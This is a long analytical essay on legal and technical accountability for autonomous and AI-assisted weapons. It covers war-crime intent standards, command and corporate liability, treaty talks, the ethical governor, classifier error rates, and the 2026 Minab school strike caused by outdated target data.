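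Suppose an operator launches an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks, and it mistakenly destroys a school bus. He meant to launch the weapon, but he neither intended to kill children nor knew that they would die. Article 32 of the Rome Statute confirms that a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element the crime requires.

Knowing of a risk would not be enough. In 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, judges of the International Criminal Court held that Article 30 requires a defendant to have foreseen the consequence as practically certain. That standard excludes recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk.

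This standard is awkward for weapons with a known error rate. If a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers in one attack out of a hundred, an operator who launches it once can expect no civilian to die. Over 500 launches, the probability of at least one such mistake is above 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The person who ordered the campaign therefore knew that civilians would die, although no single operator did. That knowledge would not make the campaign a crime. Commanders of conventional air campaigns also know that civilians will die, and the law permits some incidental deaths, although it forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive.

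Recklessness is enough under some other bodies of law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to kill or seriously injure civilians by "wilfully" attacking them. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić for the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. National law can go further. American military law punishes involuntary manslaughter by culpable negligence, and a soldier can commit dereliction of duty through simple negligence. An operator who knew that a weapon often confused buses with tanks, and launched it beside a busy road anyway, might be guilty under these rules but not under Article 30.

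Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and wounded more than two hundred. The rockets carried cluster munitions, and at that range nobody could aim them at a particular target. The same tribunal concluded that he had deliberately attacked civilians. A court could reason the same way about someone who releases an autonomous weapon over a city knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The reasoning is weaker for a weapon that passed its tests and then did something nobody expected.

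In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, considers intent to be missing in the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three people, because the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. But the operators reportedly also selected a particular petrol station in a city. Under the laws of war, a petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If this one was civilian and the operators knew it, they committed a war crime by directing an attack at it, whichever tank the software would have picked and even if nobody had died. If it was a military target, a prosecutor would have to show that the operators knew the harm to civilians would be clearly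 excessive.

The drone's autonomy makes little difference to either charge. It seems to have killed these three people because it could not steer around a building, and a cruise missile could have failed the same way. The harder obstacles are practical. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes on Ukrainian territory, but Russia is not a member, and the court cannot hold a trial without the accused. The people who programmed the flight, and most of the evidence of what they knew, are presumably in Russia.

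If the drone maker's description is accurate ("We just launch it and we know everything will be dead"), the killings near Chasiv Yar were clearly intentional. But soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who are still fighting, so nothing in the report amounts to a crime. It would be different if one of the Russians had been wounded and out of action, or had been trying to surrender. A drone that kills everyone in an area gives no one a chance to surrender, and an operator who launched it knowing that such soldiers were there could not claim that their deaths were unexpected.

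### The commander

Someone who orders a crime is guilty along with the person who carries it out, so a commander who told the drone team to hit a civilian petrol station would face the same charge as the team. Command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, is meant for commanders who gave no such order, but almost every element of it presupposes that the subordinate is a person.

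The forces under the commander must first have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. A drone cannot commit one if, as most lawyers assume, it has no intent or knowledge. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes the worry that criminal law cannot encourage responsible use if the machine acts without a guilty mind. It suggests in reply that a person still decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. But convicting that operator would again require proof of intent under Article 30.

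The commander must also have had effective control over the forces. In one sense, commanders control machines better than soldiers, because soldiers can desert or get drunk. But a commander can radio a platoon to stop, and nobody could do that with a drone that had no antenna. Courts take such practical limits into account. The International Criminal Court convicted Bemba in 2016 of failing to prevent or punish crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later its appeal judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops in another country.

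Next, the commander must have known, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. Soldiers may give warning signs such as earlier looting or threats against villagers, while the signs for a machine would be test results and records of earlier strikes. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so a commander there may have had two months of results by July. The last element is a failure to prevent, repress or report the crimes. A commander could not refer a drone to a prosecutor, but he could ground that type of drone after a bad strike.

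Some lawyers have proposed extending the doctrine of command responsibility by analogy, so that a commander would be guilty if he should have known that a weapon was likely to attack civilians and did nothing. This would end an inconsistency in which a commander who negligently fails to supervise a murderous soldier can go to prison for the soldier's crimes, while one who is just as negligent about a machine that kills the same people commits no crime under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Judges could hardly make the change themselves, because the statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. States would have to amend the statute or write the offence into their own law.

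Often no one is convicted when people make the mistakes, either. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. At least 42 people died. The American military found that members of the force had broken the laws of war but not committed war crimes, because the attack on a hospital was unintentional. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. Those who argue that autonomous weapons create a gap in criminal law should therefore explain how much wider it is than the existing one. One difference is that the Kunduz investigators could question a crew about what it saw and believed.

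### Developers and companies

A developer could be guilty of helping to commit a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who wrote careless code had no such purpose, while one who trained a drone to recognise ambulances as targets could have. A court could use the code from Zaporizhzhia to see which objects somebody had trained the drone to attack. Training it to attack propane tanks would be less incriminating than training it to attack ambulances, because armies sometimes have lawful reasons to destroy fuel.

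The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it cannot try the company that employs the engineer. Victims would have to sue the company in a national court, where governments often protect their suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of an American helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A company could try to use this defence for a learned model, though it is unclear what a "reasonably precise" specification would be for behaviour that nobody wrote down.

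Suppliers of ordinary parts are even further removed. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its Jetson Orin, a civilian product for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. The company denied selling them in Russia, and said that they were widely available from resellers and that it could not track every device. Unless Nvidia had known where the computers were going, a legal theory that made it liable for the three deaths would also have to cover the makers of the battery and the camera.

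### The state

Responsibility is much easier to establish for a state. Russia answers for what its armed forces do, and nobody has to identify the operator or prove what he was thinking. Russia could not escape responsibility by arguing that the drone acted alone, because its forces made the drone part of an attack and launched it.

But a claimant must show that the state broke a rule, and a civilian's death alone does not prove this. If the petrol station was a lawful target, the expected harm was proportionate and the attackers took all feasible precautions, the deaths involved no breach. Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Armies have long fired missiles that nobody can recall, and lawyers have not treated every such launch as unlawful. This weighs against arguing that it is always a breach to send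 a weapon that can neither check for bystanders nor receive an order to abort.

Even when a breach is clear, victims have little legal recourse. In international law a claim usually belongs to the victim's government, which may trade it away in a peace settlement. States also have immunity in one another's courts. The International Court of Justice upheld it in 2012, when it ruled that Italian courts should not have heard claims against Germany for massacres and forced labour during the Second World War.

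Ukrainians have a somewhat better prospect of compensation than most. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage in The Hague, which records claims for harm caused by Russia's invasion, including the deaths of close relatives. Because the invasion itself was unlawful, the families in Zaporizhzhia probably need not prove that this strike broke the rules on targeting. The register only collects claims for a separate body to decide, and the money to pay them has yet to be found.

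### Paying without a culprit

In her 2016 article *War Torts*, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a more general remedy. She observed that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be guilty of a war crime. A tort is a wrong for which a court orders compensation, and it need not be a crime. Crootof argued that states should be liable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the laws of war, whatever any individual had intended. She did not conclude that states must ban autonomous weapons. She compared her proposal to the nineteenth century, when industrial machinery injured workers and passengers on a new scale and tort law developed in response.

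In a second article, published in 2022, Crootof extended the idea to lawful attacks by any weapon. A state would pay for the civilian harm it caused in war, whether or not it had broken a rule. The families in Zaporizhzhia would then only have to show that a Russian weapon killed their relatives, whereas under the first version they would still have to show that the strike was a serious violation.

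States have accepted liability of this kind before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not the state was at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million.

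War torts would give victims money and an official finding about who killed their relatives. They might make armies more careful, because the state would have to pay for each error even if every soldier had followed procedure. But they would not punish anyone or, by themselves, oblige an officer to explain why he launched the weapon. A rich state might simply pay and carry on. A drone without radio links may also be hard to trace, whereas a falling satellite normally has a known owner. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

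Castellanos-Jankiewicz shares Crootof's view that the law depends too heavily on individual intent, but his remedy also covers companies. In November 2026 he proposed a binding treaty that would impose enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. He argues that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, only instructions given before launch can matter for liability. The operators may have trained the drone to recognize a type of target without ever seeing the object it will attack. He concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably during such a flight is unlikely to be prosecuted. He also objects that the UN expert group's latest report places no responsibility on the companies.

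He is right that prosecution is unlikely in such a case, and the present law is weakest in dealing with companies. But he goes too far in calling the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice an "obsolete legal fiction", because in both Ukrainian cases somebody chose an area or a building and sent armed drones there. The proposal also leaves difficult details open, such as which court would hear a claim and whether a company would be liable for a weapon that met the army's specification.

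### What states demand of people

In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons adopted the guiding principle that a person's accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In March 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the principle's continued inclusion in the draft text, but added that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. The principle rules out blaming the machine, but it does not make any particular person guilty.

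The expert group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE on LAWS) describes lethal autonomous weapons much as the American directive does, and adds that a weapon counts even if a person sets the target parameters. The Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore fit this description, even though people had chosen the petrol station. ThePrint reports that the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over such weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that this wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

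*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that the American directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate the use of these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These requirements identify people whom an inquiry could question. But the directive is internal policy, which the Pentagon can change, and it gives foreign victims no claim.

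The latest version of the directive listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates from January 2023. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by early September, and according to CSIS the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the dangers of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would also make it harder to hold commanders accountable, since they can hardly be at fault for ignoring a defect that nobody had time to find.

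The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit two categories of autonomous weapons: those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict, and those that target people directly. It does not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters in August 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC (2026) warned in a working paper that month that weapons in the second category could attack wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. Its position paper of December 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, attributes this risk to how rapidly a person's status can change just before a strike. A soldier who surrenders after the drone takes off, for example, is no longer a lawful target when it arrives.

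*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC would restrict the autonomous weapons that remained lawful to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks and radar stations. This would exclude petrol stations, which can become military targets through their use but not by nature. Under this rule, a prosecutor in the Zaporizhzhia case would not need to know whether soldiers were buying fuel at the station.

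### Meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, out of concern that an army could keep a person formally in charge who had no real influence on what the weapon did. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require people to understand the weapon well enough to predict its effects, to limit its targets and where and when it can operate, and to be able to intervene if circumstances change.

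A working paper for the UN talks, CCW GGE (2019), lists what a supervisor needs to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link. The operators in Zaporizhzhia had no link to the drone, so they could not have stopped it even if they had seen the three people. Any control had to come earlier, through the choice of target and hour and through testing whether the drone could fly round buildings.

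The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more demanding account in 2018. Their first condition, "tracking", is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so that it would hold fire when they would have reason to. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and appreciated their own moral responsibility for it. A drone that always obeys its programming could fail the first condition by attacking a tank full of surrendering soldiers. It could fail the second if the engineers understood the software and the officer understood the battle, but nobody understood how the software would behave in that battle.

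The second condition shows what a duty of control could add to criminal law. An operator's ignorance of how a weapon behaves now helps his defence. If the law obliged him to understand the weapon and limit its use, his ignorance would itself be a breach. A prosecutor could then charge him with launching a weapon he did not control, without proving that he foresaw anyone's death. But states would first have to create that offence and define control precisely enough for a soldier to know in advance whether he had it.

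### The Geneva conference

States had a chance to begin work on binding rules at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

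According to Jurist, the expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Russia argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Small Wars Journal attributes the major powers' resistance to a wish for flexibility and military advantage. It also advises against a total ban and warns that adversaries might ignore or evade one. *Warfare* adds that it is difficult to regulate a technology that may look very different in five years.

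Supporters of a treaty, led at the conference by Austria, Mexico and five other states, reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC points to anti-personnel landmines, which states first restricted and then banned when the restrictions proved inadequate.

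Russia is right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but this does not answer the main complaint from supporters of new rules, which concerns attacks that nobody intended. Rules on the design and use of the weapons would apply before anyone died, and a breach would be easier to prove than a commander's state of mind. The risk that adversaries would cheat is a better objection, but it applies to most arms treaties, and states have still found some of them worth having.

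Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. States agreed the 1997 landmine ban that way, and it requires its members to impose criminal penalties on anyone under their jurisdiction who breaks it. Russia and the United States never joined. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty could still bind its members' armies and the companies based in those countries, but it would give the families in Zaporizhzhia no new claim against Russia.

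## Can a machine be limited to applying human rules to reliable data?

Even if a treaty requires human control of a weapon, engineers still have to build one that allows it. On the advisory-only view, such a machine would apply human-written rules to reliable data. The best-known design for a weapon that follows written rules is the "ethical governor", which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed in the late 2000s. Arkin, who thinks robots could one day behave better than soldiers, intended it for weapons that fire without human approval. The same program could just as well screen an advisory system's proposals before an officer sees them.

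### The ethical governor

The name comes from the device James Watt used to stop steam engines from running too fast. In Arkin's design, one part of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor sits between that part and the weapon. It works in four steps:

1. It turns reports from sensors and other sources into statements, such as "the target is a military vehicle" or "the target is in a cemetery".
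2. It checks the proposed attack against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's orders about when its soldiers may use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for a rule that requires the attack in this mission. If there is none, the robot holds its fire.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and aiming point, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target without causing more harm than the target's military importance could justify. If it finds none, the robot again holds its fire.

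An operator can override the governor but must expressly accept responsibility for doing so. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected places. The scenario resembled a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces watched a large group of Taliban at a funeral and did not fire.

The simulation went smoothly because the program already had data on where the cemetery was and who was in it. Suppose instead that the drone finds a pickup truck outside a school, with three men inside and a long metal tube in the back. The rules are clear enough, but the governor can apply them only if it also has facts that they don't contain.

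| Rule | What the program needs to know | Where it might get this |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack civilians | Are the three men fighters? | A learned model that classifies people in video |
| Do not attack schools | Which buildings nearby are schools? | A database of protected sites |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | How many children are within range of the blast? | An estimate based on the date and time |
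| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | How great an advantage would destroying the truck bring? | A number that an officer entered before the mission |

Suppose the officer decided that destroying such a truck could justify at most one civilian death. If the program estimates that twenty children are in range and that each has a one in ten chance of dying, it calculates an expected two deaths and does not fire. If its calendar lists a school holiday, it calculates zero expected deaths and fires, even if the school is open that day for examinations.

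A better camera might show who is in the truck, but no instrument measures military advantage. The law does not specify how many deaths a given advantage justifies, so someone has to choose the number. In one way this fits the advisory-only view, since an inquiry can ask the officer why she chose it, but she made that choice before anyone had seen this truck or this school.

### Can morality be written as rules?

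The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that moral judgement cannot be written down as a list of rules that someone with no moral understanding could apply correctly in every case. If a machine can only follow such a list, it cannot make the judgements that killing in war requires, however good its sensors are. They also argued that a machine that did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, and this objection would stand even if such a list could be written.

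The rule against attacking schools has an exception, because a school loses its protection while soldiers use it for military purposes. Somebody has to decide whether the exception applies when a patrol shelters there from the rain, an hour after a mortar team has left, or while the caretaker's family is still living in the basement. A programmer can add a clause for each case, but the new clauses will contain words like "use" and "feasible" that also need interpretation.

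Soldiers follow written rules too, but they also rely on knowledge that the rules leave out. Armies can put the rules of engagement on a short card, without a complete theory of ethics, because soldiers already know what a school is and why it matters. When the card does not cover a case, the army expects the soldier to use his judgement and may punish him if he doesn't. Written rules alone are more likely to be enough for narrow tasks. A ship's defences against incoming missiles on the open sea can manage with a few rules about speed and direction, because there are hardly any civilians to consider.

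Another reply is that a machine no longer needs a list, because a learned model can pick up a distinction from thousands of examples, much as children learn what counts as cruel without a definition. If its answers in new cases matched those of experienced officers, it would not matter that nobody could write down how it reached them. Keshet and Semler would still disagree about whether this was judgement, but the argument about lists would be much weaker.

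This second reply seems to me a good answer to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, but people who hold the advisory-only view cannot use it, because that view requires people to supply the rules. People who train a model supply examples, labels for the examples and a measure of success, and the training process produces the rule from these. Nobody wrote the rule, so nobody can defend it in the way an officer can defend a line in the rules of engagement.

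### Why most systems learn instead

Engineers turned to learned models mainly because they could not write adequate rules for seeing, let alone for morality. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes the problem for readers in the armed forces. Programs that reason from written facts and rules are still useful. One planned logistics for the Gulf War of 1991, and navigation systems find routes in a similar way. But these programs need a tidy description of the world, and a camera provides only imperfect measurements. A programmer can write the rule that schools have playgrounds, but must still specify which arrangements of pixels are playgrounds.

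A learned model avoids this. Its input is a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a satellite image, and its output might be 1 for "school" and 0 for "no school". An engineer chooses a type of mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. A training program then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples as closely as possible, without anyone writing a rule about playgrounds. The finished model usually outputs a probability, such as 0.93, that a particular building is a school.

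The method also explains the mistakes. The model tends to be accurate where it has plenty of correct training examples, but where it has few or none, it still produces an answer, which may be far from the truth. Stadelmann and colleagues add that most models stop learning once they are in use. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it closely resembles places that enemy forces used in earlier conflicts. But civilians have begun using the site to distribute goods since the training data was collected. The system has recognised the pattern correctly, but the pattern no longer reliably indicates enemy use.

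A system that raises an alarm only when something departs sharply from the norm may also fail to flag a gradual shift that would worry an experienced analyst.

Some AI errors look absurd to people. A language model was given a riddle which stated that a surgeon was a boy's father and asked who the surgeon was to the boy. It answered "his mother". That is the right answer to a similar riddle that is common on the internet, and the model followed the familiar version instead of the one it was given. Developers can train later models not to make this mistake, but a military user should worry more about the cases nobody has thought to test, especially since an enemy will look for them.

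Small error rates add up over many images, as they do over many launches. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that judges 95 per cent of single images correctly but has about a 79 per cent chance of making at least one mistake on an object that requires thirty images. The calculation assumes that mistakes on different images are unrelated, which they often are not. Even so, a model that looks reliable in a test can still be unreliable in a job that uses it many times.

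The paper overstates its case when it says that an AI system will report any result with optimistic confidence. As it acknowledges elsewhere, engineers can compare several models or calibrate a model's stated confidence, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about nine times in ten. These methods are least dependable when conditions differ from those in the cases used for calibration, and conditions change constantly in war.

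### Rules around a learned model

A designer can still put written rules around a learned model, and modern targeting systems generally combine the two. The ethical governor would fit this arrangement. A model would classify a truck as military, and the rules would determine what happens next.

Rules written by people can guarantee a good deal about a machine's behaviour when they depend on quantities it measures reliably. A programmer can write a rule that a drone must never release a weapon outside a certain area, after a certain hour, or within 500 metres of any location on a list of protected sites. Other engineers can check the code, and for simple software they can prove that no output of the model, however bizarre, will make the drone break the rule.

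But their proof is conditional. The drone will not attack within 500 metres of a listed school, provided that its own position data are correct. The rule does not protect a school missing from the list. Similarly, a rule against attacking anyone the model classifies as a civilian does not protect civilians the model misclassifies.

Mathematicians can also prove things about the learned model itself. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of small neural networks in an experimental system for preventing collisions between aircraft. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could state exactly which situations the proof covered. Nobody can state that exactly which arrangements of pixels show a school. Researchers can prove that slightly altering the pixels of a particular image will not change the model's answer, but that answer may be wrong.

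### What a 95 per cent accurate classifier does in a town

Even a correct figure for a model's accuracy can mislead someone who does not know how common its targets are. Imagine a town of 10,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are fighters. A model uses drone video and phone records to classify everyone as a fighter or a civilian, and it gets 95 per cent of each group right.

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
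|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The model flags 680 people, of whom only 190, about 28 per cent, are fighters. An officer who hears that the system is 95 per cent accurate may well suppose that 95 per cent of the people on her list are fighters, when almost three quarters are civilians. The town has so many more civilians than fighters that wrongly flagging a small share of the civilians adds more people to the list than correctly flagging nearly all the fighters.

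The same model would do far better at a remote camp where half the people were fighters, because 95 per cent of those it flagged would be fighters. So a commander cannot judge a proposal from the model's test results alone. She also needs an estimate of what share of the people in the area are fighters, and somebody has to produce that estimate from reports that may be old or biased.

The model's error rate on civilians would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for nine out of ten flagged people in the town to be fighters. A second check could come close to that without a more accurate model. If an independent system with the same accuracy examined the 680 people, it would flag about 180 of the fighters and 25 of the civilians, so 88 per cent of those flagged twice would be fighters. But the second system has to make different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same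 phone records, both may flag a civilian who borrowed a fighter's phone.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's figure is 156. At least two missiles hit the site, or three by some accounts. The school was sending its pupils home because the war had started, and many parents had not yet arrived. According to a Red Crescent doctor, teachers had moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the next missile struck there.

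The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced the school off from the base, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that anyone could have learned of the school online. Boys and girls attended it, on separate floors.

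The United States had still not updated its record of the building. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, though President Trump had suggested that Iran might be to blame. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

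Suspicion quickly fell on AI because the campaign depended on the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions, and that it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel used Maven to help them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had prepared many of those targets long before.

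Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike and relied on former officers and people familiar with the campaign. These sources blamed the human analysts who maintain the target lists. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on such a list for years, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a careful comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school.

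Later reports moved some of the blame to commanders and some to the use of AI. In July, Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) stated that the warnings were built into the platform on which the military develops its targets.

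An analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the unpublished internal inquiry, which Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) lists as outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Erfan's partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), adds staff cuts to the list, although its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

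These accounts can be reconciled. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and planners may then have trusted software that used the record without checking it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. No report has yet established that a model picked out the school, and nearly everything known about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials.

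Albergotti reported that by March Palantir had given no sign of wanting to remove people from decisions to strike, although people who knew its plans said it expected language models to do more of the planning. Anthropic and other developers had publicly worried that the military would one day ask such models to make targeting decisions. But keeping a person in charge does not correct the record that person relies on. Maven could have worked as its makers intended and still displayed a naval base where there was a school.

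The Pentagon has published no findings. By June, according to Airwars, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". But members of Congress said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April. A US official told CNN that the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold back the findings until after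 the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

### Who keeps the database true?

The ethical governor would probably have allowed the strike on Minab. It would have looked up the building, found it listed as a naval base, and correctly applied the rules, which don't protect naval bases from attack. Its estimate of civilian deaths would also have been low. The rule against attacking schools was adequate and, as far as anyone knows, the software could have applied it if the data had identified the building as a school.

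Data about a town stay reliable only as long as people keep checking them. The record of the building in Minab was accurate when somebody made it, but it became false because the building changed and nobody revised the entry. An army can assign the work of checking such records to particular people.

The Central Intelligence Agency did hold people to this duty after an earlier mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The embassy had moved in 1996, and the databases meant to protect it did not have the new address. The agency dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. The mistake involved no learned model, and armies have had since 1999 to learn that lists of protected sites go out of date.

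American doctrine divides the duty to verify a target among several posts. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the records, but Just Security notes that this does not relieve the officers who develop a target, the lawyers who review it or the commander who approves it of responsibility. They are supposed to check current intelligence instead of accepting the label they inherit. The law requires only feasible checks, and a patrol under fire cannot send for new satellite images. The building in Minab, however, had stood in plain view for a decade. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the first reports that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

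If people cannot recheck thousands of targets before the first day of a war, that is a reason to attack fewer of them that day, or to start with those checked recently. It is also a reason to use software for the checking. Software could search the web for every address on a target list and compare each building's latest image with one from the year an analyst last confirmed its use. The comparison would have to go back that far because a system that looks only for sudden changes could miss a conversion that took three years.

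A written rule can handle the age of a record well, since software can read a date far more reliably than it can recognise a school. If CNN's sources are right, the American platform warned its users, and commanders went ahead anyway. A stricter rule would have blocked each old entry until a named person confirmed it or signed a statement accepting the risk. Arkin's governor handles overrides in much the same way. Someone in a hurry might still have signed, but investigators would have known whom to question.

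An army also has to learn from its errors. American analysts normally review a strike in three stages, the last of which examines all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reported that this last stage had not begun by early July. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with those involved, although sources said the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes to avoid mistakes. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often begins with "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies what armies already do. He added that armies seldom ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

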